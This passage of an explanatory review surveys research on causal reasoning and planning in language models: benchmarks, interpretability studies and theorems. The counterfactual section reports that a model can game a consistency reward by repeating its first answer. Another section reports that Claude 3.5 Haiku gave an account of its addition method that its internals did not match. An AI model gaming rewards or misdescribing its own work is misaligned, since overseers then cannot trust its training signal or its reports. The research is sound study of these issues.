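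Pearl's argument conflates the text with the world it describes. In training, a model learns about the text at the level of association, such as which words tend to follow which. But those associations can contain facts about the world at the level of intervention. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the theorem and make it precise by describing one causal model as "meta" to another if observing the first answers questions about interventions in the second. For example, a system could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains or by reading the Wikipedia article.

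"Causal Parrots" concludes that language models "cannot be causal", even though the text they learn from can state causal facts. It conjectures that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the answer and repeating it reduced the training loss. On this view, models will also repeat false causal claims.

The conjecture is hard to test. Zečević and colleagues say that proving it would require finding the process that put causal facts into the text, then showing that those facts are the best answers under the training objective and that models give them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, and they tested only whether models give the right answers. Such tests cannot distinguish a parrot from a model that has learned a general method.

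They also suggest that learning from measurements counts as understanding, while reading an article does not. By that standard, hardly anyone understands that smoking causes cancer, since few people have run a study. Their better point is that someone who has memorised many causal facts may still be unable to reason about a new case.

Training on text may introduce errors of its own. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models capture correlations between words, so two unrelated events may seem connected because one is usually mentioned before the other. In *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch draws nearly the opposite conclusion. On his account, a model is trained on similar word sequences in a huge variety of contexts and learns which changes make a difference to what follows, much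 as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because experimenters choose what to vary, whereas writers vary their words for reasons of their own. A hidden cause could still link two words, as the coin links the lamps.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

The parrots view predicts that a passively trained system will fail on causal structures absent from its training data. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a system that learns by imitation and can act only after training. They reasoned that a learner does not need to know every causal structure in advance if it learns a strategy for finding them. Suppose an expert always changes each variable in turn, observes what happens and then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that copies these steps in a new situation will collect the information it needs, even though it performed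 no experiments during training.

One experiment used networks of five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every episode. The agent had five steps in which to change variables and observe the effects, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It used a transformer as its memory and learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. In training, D never affected E, either directly or through other variables, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D.

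The agent discovered this link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy significantly more closely than any of four simpler ones, two of which relied on correlations. Further experiments confirmed that the agent had to intervene during the test, not just observe. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the agent also learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had not seen that combination before.

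Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on next-token prediction. One feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object's features to find out which feature mattered, and then had to choose among new objects. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla succeeded when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

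Explanations could even make up for evidence missing from the data by supplying a causal assumption. In another experiment, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture together, so agents could not tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape.

These results refute the claim that passive training can never produce a general method for finding causes, but they do not show that today's models have a good one. The causal structures were small and contained no loops, the experts behaved almost perfectly, and the researchers chose Chinchilla's examples by how well they worked on the two familiar features. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

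### Learning by acting

Most current language models also go through reinforcement learning, so they do not learn only from text that other people wrote. When the travel company's coding agent changes one line and reruns the tests, it sets a variable from outside, and the outcome is evidence about an intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out learning from such evidence, and Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning under intervention in their table of the three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a similar table that puts multi-armed bandits at that level. In these problems, a learner tries several options and observes the reward from each. Both tables leave the machine learning entry blank at the counterfactual level.

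How much this helps depends on what the model can change. A model that practises on mathematics problems intervenes only on its own writing. It can learn which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers, but it learns nothing about medicine that way. A coding agent can learn about software because its training lets it alter and run real programs.

A model may also fail to use experimental evidence it has. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained transformers with about 26 million weights on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, increasing X increased Y, but a hidden cause made the two move in opposite directions when nobody intervened. Raising the share of experimental examples in training from none to all did not make the models better at predicting the direction of the effect.

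The records in the context window mattered much more. A model given only observations predicted the right direction in 7 of 50 worlds and the reverse in 29, which is unsurprising because those observations do not determine the answer. A model given half observations and half experimental results had relevant evidence, but it was right in only 18 worlds and predicted the reverse in 19. One given only experimental results was right in 41. When Xun erased the observations from the mixed context, the same model was right in seven of nine worlds. Its weights evidently contained the ability, but the observations suppressed it. These were small models in an artificial setting, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems. The experiment does show that a critic who is wrong about the data can still be right that the model confuses correlation with causation.

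### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A theorem by two Google DeepMind researchers approaches the problem from the other side. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, start from an agent that already copes well with changes in its environment and prove that it must have learned a causal model. They do not assume anything about the agent's architecture or training, but they do assume the following about its task:

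- The agent's decision does not alter the things on which its score depends. Forecasting tomorrow's weather meets this condition, but repairing a website does not.
- Some changes in the environment alter which decision is best.
- The agent does well after any local intervention, meaning a change to one variable that takes no account of the others, and after any random mixture of such interventions. They may affect every relevant variable, including hidden ones.
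- The agent knows what has changed.

The last condition only makes the agent's task easier, so an agent coping with unknown changes needs everything it would need for known ones.

If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences its score. This holds for almost all environments, in the same technical sense as before. If the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can use it to make good decisions after such changes.

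The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether lamp Y is on. The engineer forces Y off with probability p and otherwise forces X on, and tells the agent the value of p. In model A, Y is on with probability 0.9(1 − p), so the best guess switches from "on" to "off" at p = 4/9. In model B, the probability is 0.5(1 − p), so "off" is the best guess whenever p is above zero. An outsider can therefore use the agent's guesses to work out how the lamps are connected, without looking inside the agent.

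This result supports Pearl's belief that robust intelligence needs causal models, but it weakens the argument that neural networks lack them because nobody built them in. A network that adapts well enough has a causal model in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one, even if no component looks like a causal diagram.

Richens and Everitt do not show that any language model adapts this well. They also stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, so the theorem does not remove the need for experiments or assumptions. They expected the result to extend to tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, as a coding agent's do. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation". A separate theorem in *General agents contain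 world models* (2025) is relevant to planning.

### Knowing, inferring and discovering

Much of the dispute arises because "causal reasoning" covers three abilities. One is knowing causal facts, such as that aspirin relieves headaches. A model can learn these from text, and the theorem does not prevent it. The parrots view is most convincing here, since the model may be unable to tell a well-tested claim from a popular mistake.

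Another task is drawing conclusions from a causal model that someone supplies. If a prompt describes model B and asks what happens when the engineer forces X on, the answer of 0.5 follows from the description, so the AI system needs no further data and only has to calculate correctly. Memorised facts cannot explain success with unfamiliar variables. In tests by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-4 with worked examples correctly answered every question about causal chains of invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", but they object that a system may be copying the reasoning in the examples. Longer and less familiar problems are a better test, and results on those are mixed.

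The third ability is discovering a causal relationship that appears in neither the training text nor the prompt. The theorem applies in full here, to people as much as to machines. Suppose the travel company's bookings fall in a week that had both a software update and a public holiday. The company's records may fit either explanation, and if they do, a better language model could not determine from them which is correct. But if the scaffold lets the agent show the old version of the website to a random half of visitors, the agent can measure the effect of the update directly. The agent then needs permission to run an experiment and the skill to design it, rather than a new architecture.

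An experiment this week would still not prove what last week's bookings would have been without the update. To infer that, the agent, like a human analyst, would need assumptions about how similar the two weeks were.

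## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

A language model that outputs "smoking causes cancer" may only be repeating its training text. A correct answer is evidence of causal reasoning only if the model could not have produced it from memorized text or cues in the question's wording. Researchers can check this by renaming the variables in a question, which should not change the answer, or by reversing a cause and its effect, which often should. Comparing the model's results with those of a simple program and an ordinary person on the same questions also helps. Few published tests meet all of these conditions.

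### One question worked by hand

The best-known test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Software generates its yes-or-no questions and computes the answers from a causal model. *CRAwDAD* (2025) uses a version with 10,112 questions, roughly a third on each of Pearl's three levels. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, each question states the causal links and the numbers, so CLadder tests whether a language model can calculate with a causal model it is given.

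*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) includes a deliberately absurd example. Among patients not assigned a drug, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the drug, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. The question is whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol.

Suppose that being assigned the drug affects whether a patient has a sister, that having a sister affects cholesterol, and that something unobserved affects both. Comparing patients with and without sisters would then be misleading. But if the assignment has nothing to do with the unobserved factor, and affects cholesterol only through sisters, it can serve as a natural experiment. It lowers the share of patients with a sister by 40 percentage points and raises the share with low cholesterol by 5. The effect of having a sister is therefore

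(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = 0.05 / −0.40 = −0.125.

If the effect is the same for everyone, having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 percentage points, and the answer is no.

A model could also answer no without calculating anything, because it's common knowledge that sisters don't affect cholesterol. CLadder therefore includes questions with invented words, where common sense doesn't help. The example might say that 71% of patients not assigned zory have gwet and 48% have plim, while 76% of patients assigned zory have gwet and 8% have plim, and then ask whether plim increases the chance of gwet. The calculation is the same as before. Comparing only the gwet percentages would wrongly suggest yes, because 76 is more than 71.

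Yu and Zhou gave the original question to Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, and it answered no with 98.8% confidence. When they replaced some of the words with placeholders, it answered yes with 54.7% confidence. They chose this example for its large drop in confidence, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### The first results

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported some of the most encouraging early results. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 identified which of two variables causes the other with 97% accuracy, and answered counterfactual questions with 92% accuracy. The pairs came from a well-known public collection, so Kıcıman's group tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the beginning of each row and asking for the rest. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) reports that it recalled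 61% of the remaining cells and 25% of whole rows correctly, and considers the gap between these figures and the model's accuracy promising. But a model can learn that altitude affects temperature without memorising any row of a table. The 97% accuracy is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned many causal facts, but provides little evidence about whether it could work out new ones.

Early models did much worse on CLadder, where random guessing scores 50%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites published scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4.

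A third test, Corr2Cause, requires a model to infer causal links from correlations. Suppose a system has only three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden causes and no causal loops. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If C caused both A and B, or if influence ran between A and B in a chain through C, in either direction, then A and B would normally correlate. So A and B must both cause C, and the conclusion "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose instead that A and B correlate but become independent once C is known. A could cause B through C, B could cause A through C, or C could cause both, so the same conclusion is invalid.

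Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, generated over 200,000 such problems with two to six variables and tested 17 models. Because most of the conclusions are invalid, always answering "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid conclusions a model finds with the share of its "valid" verdicts that are correct. GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. It found 48% of the valid conclusions, but only 21% of its "valid" verdicts were correct.

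After further training, the best model, a version of the older language model RoBERTa, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 67.9 when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 55.5 when they reworded the conclusions. The model had evidently learned a lot about the wording of the problems.

These negative results come from models available by April 2023, and later work suggests that the way researchers posed the problems caused part of the difficulty. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues divided each problem into the steps of a standard method for finding causal links and asked the model to do one step at a time. Given these steps, the models could carry out much of the method. Five models improved, and the gains held when the variables were renamed and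 the problems reworded.

### High scores on CLadder

CLadder scores have risen a great deal since 2023. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's software and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. Because the questions were new, the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the software leaves patterns in every question it generates, and a model that has seen enough of these questions can learn the patterns instead of causal inference.

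For many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two percentages gives the right answer, but this method fails on the sister question. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on superficial features of the text, and it got 87% right. They also trained four language models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% at first and above 94% after 16,000 examples, and the smallest improved about as fast as one ten times its size. Many copies of CLadder questions have been online since 2023, so newer commercial models may well have trained on some of them.

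Clarke and colleagues then deleted information needed for a causal calculation. When they removed the background and the causal links, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed percentages, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They concluded that the models most likely rely on superficial patterns.

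These deletions are weaker evidence than they seem. A reader who knows the subject can often guess the causal links from the story and from which percentages the question gives. Yu and Zhou print the sister question without its links, and a reader can still solve it. A student who guesses well without the figures may also still calculate when given them.

Two other findings are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from the word "hard-working". They also tested leading models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, and the models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. A general method for causal inference should have worked on both tests. The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so these questions also contain patterns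 that help predict the answers, but the language models apparently did not use them. Written reasoning can make a large difference on formal problems, so the CounterBench result should not be assumed to hold in other settings without a new test.

A language model that scores 90% on CLadder may therefore be making sound causal inferences, but the score does not show that it is. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the software that generates such questions secret, or at least comparing every language model with a simple program trained on the same public data.

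Another way to control for memory is to write questions about recent events. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a test called CausalProbe 2024, and added a statistical check for whether a model had already trained on the texts. According to Yu and Zhou's summary, it concluded that language models manage only the shallower of two levels of causal reasoning. That finding is also about older models, and any such set of questions soon becomes less reliable because newer models may have trained on the texts.

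### Replacing familiar words

Yu and Zhou's own experiment, from June 2026, measures how much models depend on familiar words. They took 1,500 CLadder questions and replaced variable names such as "smoking" with placeholders such as X₁, leaving the numbers and causal links unchanged. They also replaced every noun in two multiple-choice tests, CRASS (everyday counterfactuals) and e-CARE (everyday causes and effects). The table shows average accuracy for nine open-weight models with at least 70 billion weights.

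| Test | Original words | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention questions | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% |

Five smaller models lost slightly more accuracy on CLadder, falling from 61.8% to 54.2%. The losses were largest on subjects people already have firm beliefs about, such as vaccines (21.3 percentage points) and smoking (12.1). The average loss was practically zero on CLadder's nonsense questions, which had no familiar words to remove. This is good evidence that the models got some of their correct answers from what they had already learned about vaccines and smoking.

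The result is much weaker evidence that language models cannot reason without familiar words. In the main experiments, the models had to answer each CLadder question in a single token, so they could not write out a calculation like the one for the sister question. Yu and Zhou also tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, and it lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. They did not test closed commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on the placeholder version when its prompt included five example questions with answers, more than the 64.0% it scored on the original questions without examples. The model therefore had at least some ability that it did not show without the examples.

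Some of the replacements also damaged the questions. In one printed example, freckles are X₃ in the figures but X₂ in the question, so a careful reader could not answer it. The large losses on CRASS and e-CARE are even harder to interpret, because those tests depend on knowing what things are. For example, whether an X₁ will break when it falls on an X₂ depends on whether X₁ is a glass or a pillow.

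### Counterfactual questions

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, asked models whether each number from 1 to 50 is divisible by 6, then asked again under a counterfactual assumption. GPT-3.5 answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got more than 25% of the counterfactual ones wrong. GPT-4 made few errors on either.

They also used two measures from the theory of causation, for numbers up to 400. The probability of necessity is the chance that a number divisible by both 3 and 6 would not have been divisible by 6 if it had not been divisible by 3. The true value is 1. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a number divisible by neither would have been divisible by 6 if it had been divisible by 3. The true value is about 0.5, because half of those numbers are even. GPT-4's answers implied values of 0.984 and 0.505. The problem is simple, but the result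 counts against Lin and colleagues' argument that a model trained on factual questions cannot generalise to counterfactual ones.

Lin and colleagues' own method, double counterfactual consistency, checks whether a model can make a change to a question and then undo it. For example, a model works out that three nights at a hotel charging $100 a night cost $300. It then changes the question so that guests who stay three nights get $50 off, and answers $250. When it removes the discount, the answer should be $300 again. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer, because it only compares the first answer with the last.

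The method can measure how consistent a model is, filter answers by making the model try again until the first and last agree (which took about four attempts on average), and supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues tried it on six small open models. On school mathematics problems with an added condition, both filtering and training substantially improved accuracy. On problems about short computer programs, the Llama models improved while others got worse. On the original mathematics problems, the method gave little or no gain over simply showing the model examples.

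A model can easily game the reward by ignoring both changes and repeating its first answer, which makes it perfectly consistent. In the standard version, it can see that answer while writing the last one. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent such gaming. They suggest running the three steps separately when the risk matters, though this takes more computation. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning, and the improvement on altered problems with known answers is better evidence.

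These problems all have one correct answer, but many real counterfactual questions don't. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. A second model, GPT-5.4, divided each answer into causal links and checked whether the text supported each one. It also scored the answer against a list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two results.

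GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. In weak answers, every model's most common fault was a gap between a cause and its supposed effect. Drifting from the premise was less common, affecting 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30.3% of Claude's.

Wang and colleagues tested models that were strong at the time, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better ones. GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 does not mean that 35% of its reasoning was wrong. The first measure takes off marks when an answer leaves a link unstated, and Wang and colleagues say that it does not judge whether the links are true. The judge belongs to the same model family as the top scorer, but its scores agreed fairly well with human ones (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between people), so they are useful for comparing answers.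 We would need to know what a good historian or engineer would score to tell whether 64.6 is a poor result.

### Comparison with people

In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the psychologists Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) compared models with people more directly. They gave 100 people in Britain and two OpenAI models 20 new problems in which a familiar tool is missing. In one, the task is to carry water without a glass. People associate two of the four options, a plate and a fork, with a glass, but neither would work. The right answer is a swimming cap, which can hold water when turned upside down but has no obvious connection with a glass, so a model that relies on association should choose badly.

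People got 85.8% right, and GPT-4o got 85.0% when it assessed each option in writing before choosing. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7% across all its settings, most of which did not allow written reasoning, while GPT-4o's comparable average was 74.5%. GPT-4o reached the human level only when it could reason in writing. GPT-3.5 often mentioned that a swimming cap is waterproof, but then said that its purpose is to keep water out.

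In an earlier version of this experiment by Yiu and colleagues, which used different questions, GPT-4 scored clearly lower (75.9%) than adults (95.7%) and children (85.2%). These results are dated and the newer test has only 20 questions, but they are a counterexample to the claim that a system without physical experience can choose objects only by association.

### Which ability each test measures

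Kıcıman's pairs and e-CARE mainly test whether a model knows causal facts, and even models from 2023 and 2024 did well on such questions. The tool problems require a model to combine facts about objects in an unfamiliar way. The open what-if questions are harder because the model has to supply the causal facts itself and follow their consequences through many steps.

CLadder, CounterBench, the divisibility problems and Lin and colleagues' altered mathematics problems test the ability to draw conclusions from a supplied model or rule. GPT-4's success with divisibility shows that language models can sometimes do this, but the CounterBench scores suggest that even leading models do not do it reliably. Most of *Caliper*'s evidence on this ability is inconclusive because it comes from models that were not allowed to write out their reasoning.

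These tests provide the least evidence about whether language models can discover new causal relationships. Corr2Cause tests one part of this ability, inferring causes from statistics that someone else has collected, but its well-known negative result is from 2023. The other part is deciding what to change and observe, which Lampinen and colleagues tested with small artificial systems and the older model Chinchilla. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are good evidence that a leading model of 2026 can learn from the effects of its own actions.

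But in a turn-based game, the player can usually see what each move did, whereas several things may affect the travel company's bookings in the same week. A stricter test would give an agent records from several such weeks and let it run, say, five experiments. Researchers could then score its choice of experiments as well as its conclusion, and compare both with those of human analysts who had the same records and could also run five experiments.

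## Planning in systems trained to predict the next token

An agent that may run only five experiments faces a small planning problem, because it has to consider what each result would let it do next. Critics argue that a model trained to predict the next token can only imitate plans it has read, and they can cite a simple task on which such training fails completely. But researchers have also found look-ahead inside trained networks that nobody programmed to do it.

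### States, actions and goals

A planning problem consists of possible states, actions that turn one state into another, a starting state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state that meets the goal. The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, where each action moves a block with nothing on top of it to the table or onto another such block. In one problem, block C starts on block A, A and B start on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

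The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Putting B on C first would achieve half of the goal at once, but it would leave A at the bottom of a stack of three, which would have to be taken apart to free it. Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, so anyone can check them all, but ten blocks allow almost 59 million.

Someone is planning if they reject the tempting move because they see where it leads. A program could produce the same three moves without planning. It might have memorized them, since this puzzle appears in many textbooks, or it might follow a list supplied by a person. It might also react to one state at a time, using the rule "put every block on the table, then build the tower from the bottom up". That rule solves every Blocksworld problem without look-ahead, though it often takes more moves than necessary.

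A coding agent replacing a company's payment system could likewise make progress without planning, by copying a published checklist, following the manager's list of steps, or fixing whatever error appears next. It is planning if it keeps the old customer records for now because it foresees needing them for refunds in the third week. Testers can make recall harder by disguising the names in a problem, and they can expose systems that only react by including tempting wrong moves, but no single test separates these cases perfectly.

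### Whether one token at a time rules out planning

Probability theory offers a quick reply to the argument that a model cannot plan because it writes one token after another. The probability of any text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …) = P(r<sub>1</sub>) × P(r<sub>2</sub> | r<sub>1</sub>) × …

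A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write good plans as often as the people it learned from. It would have to take account of what comes later to give "put C on the table" a high probability as the first move. So producing one token at a time does not rule out planning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this reply but point out that it shows only that a suitable predictor exists. They worry more that training may never produce an accurate one. They set aside the common objection that small errors multiply over a long answer, because it concerns carrying out a plan and a program that checks the answer and backtracks might correct the errors.

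### The path-star task

To show this, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle that is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal. It uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central point. The network receives the central point as its start, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the graph's links. It has to write out the path from start to goal.

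Suppose the links are 4→58, 12→90, 7→31, 90→26, 7→12 and 31→4, the start is 7 and the goal is 26. From 7, the path can go to 31 or 12, and the nearby links don't show which is right. But the only link to 26 comes from 90, and the only link to 90 comes from 12, so the answer is 7, 12, 90, 26.

In ordinary training, the network is given all the correct tokens before the one it must predict, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts 90, it already has 7 and 12, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 12. It can predict 26 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

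The network quickly learns the shortcut, so 12 is the only token left that could train it to look ahead. To predict 12, it has to trace the whole path back from the goal internally, and a single wrong step makes its prediction no better than chance. Training improves a network by small adjustments, but here an almost correct method doesn't improve the prediction at all. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, only one of the 100,000 possible combinations would improve it.

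Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two kinds of transformer and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, on 200,000 such graphs. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the first step at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. To confirm the cause, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, and the networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

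Two changes to the training helped. In "teacherless" training, the network sees placeholders instead of the earlier part of the answer, so it has to work out the whole path from the graph. Most networks could not learn even the training examples this way, but on some of the easier graphs they also solved new cases. They learned the points nearest the goal first, as one would expect if they were working backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that this change did not work consistently. The other change was to ask for the path in reverse, from goal to start. Even networks trained from scratch could then solve the task.

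The experiment shows that next-token training can fail when the first token of an answer depends on a long calculation that the answer leaves out. It does not show that such training can never solve a planning problem, because the reversed version also uses next-token prediction and teacher forcing. If a model first writes the path backwards as a chain of thought, each step is easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree that their result is compatible with proofs that written intermediate steps make hard tasks learnable.

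They suspect that the same problem affects fiction. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, though its author had to invent the backstory first. A network could learn to write a plausible resolution from the preceding pages without learning to prepare one. They did not test this conjecture.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A model's own account of its method is poor evidence about whether it plans. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer described the standard method of carrying the 1. Inside the network, however, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Researchers therefore change something inside a network and observe how its output changes.

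Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They removed the engine's search program, leaving only the network, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so researchers can see which squares its calculations depend on. They selected 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

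Researchers tested whether a chess network's choice of move depends on the move it would make after the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position, then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into the original. When they did this for the square where the later move would land, the probability of the correct first move dropped by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, even the most influential of the other squares had a much smaller effect.

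Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. It does this through one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control the network's attention. Setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. These results show that the network uses the information about the later move. A simple program could also read the later move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights, but this shows only that the information is present.

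This is a clear counterexample to the claim that look-ahead needs a separate search component, but it has limits. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that it considers several lines and handles information up to seven moves ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network may have the mechanism and not act on it. The network also learned from games in which an earlier version had used search, and look-ahead is more useful in chess than in predicting most text.

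### Rhymes and articles

Rhyming poetry is a better test of planning in language models, because a poet who waits until the last word to choose a rhyme may find that nothing fits. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that an internal feature for "rabbit", a pattern of activity that represents the word, was active before the model wrote the word. When they altered the planned word, the model changed both the ending of the line and the words leading up to it.

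*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal feature representing a future word, and that feature must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Reading a future word from a network's activity is not enough to show planning, because a program that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 also has a predictable future but does not plan.

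Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The easiest test was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to predict "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar test, smaller models could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

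To test whether the features caused the choice, the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, and the models became worse at choosing "an". In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying the features' activity by five made them choose "an" much more often, while strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. Multiplying the activity also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so these models had part of the mechanism even though they could not use it reliably.

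Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in rhyming couplets. They weakened the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without interference. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. The model mostly began the line without having chosen a rhyme word, then retrieved the required sound from the earlier text as it neared the end. It sometimes planned a short phrase such as "in the night", but seldom anything longer.

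Other models differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is active at the end of a couplet's first line and at the following line break, but not at the break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports on small programs trained to predict the coming rhyme from a network's activity at the line break and just after it. Prediction was better from the line break, by a margin that grew from 0.11 in a Gemma-3 model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in one with 27 billion. This fits the finding that planning grows with size, although such prediction alone cannot show that a model uses the information.

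Planning one word or one line ahead is far from planning a month's work. These studies matter because they show that next-token training can produce the kind of mechanism critics said it could not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason models plan so little. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is then given the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, so it may create more pressure to plan.

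### What success at many goals requires

A theorem shows what any agent must have learned if it can reach a wide range of goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind define a world model as a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
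- Every state is reachable from every other, the probabilities never change, and at least two actions are available.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, including choices between such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every such probability, with an error of at most

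√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose restarting a server works 90% of the time, and the agent is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The estimate of the restart's success rate is within about 0.14 of the true value if the agent can handle goals with up to 11 subgoals, and within 0.045 if it can handle goals with up to 101.

This proof, like that of Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models, relies on the point at which the agent changes its choice. If the agent can aim either for at most k successful restarts in 100 attempts or for more than k, the value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often a restart works. A world model is necessary only when goals take several steps, because an agent can be perfect at goals it can reach in one step without having learned these probabilities.

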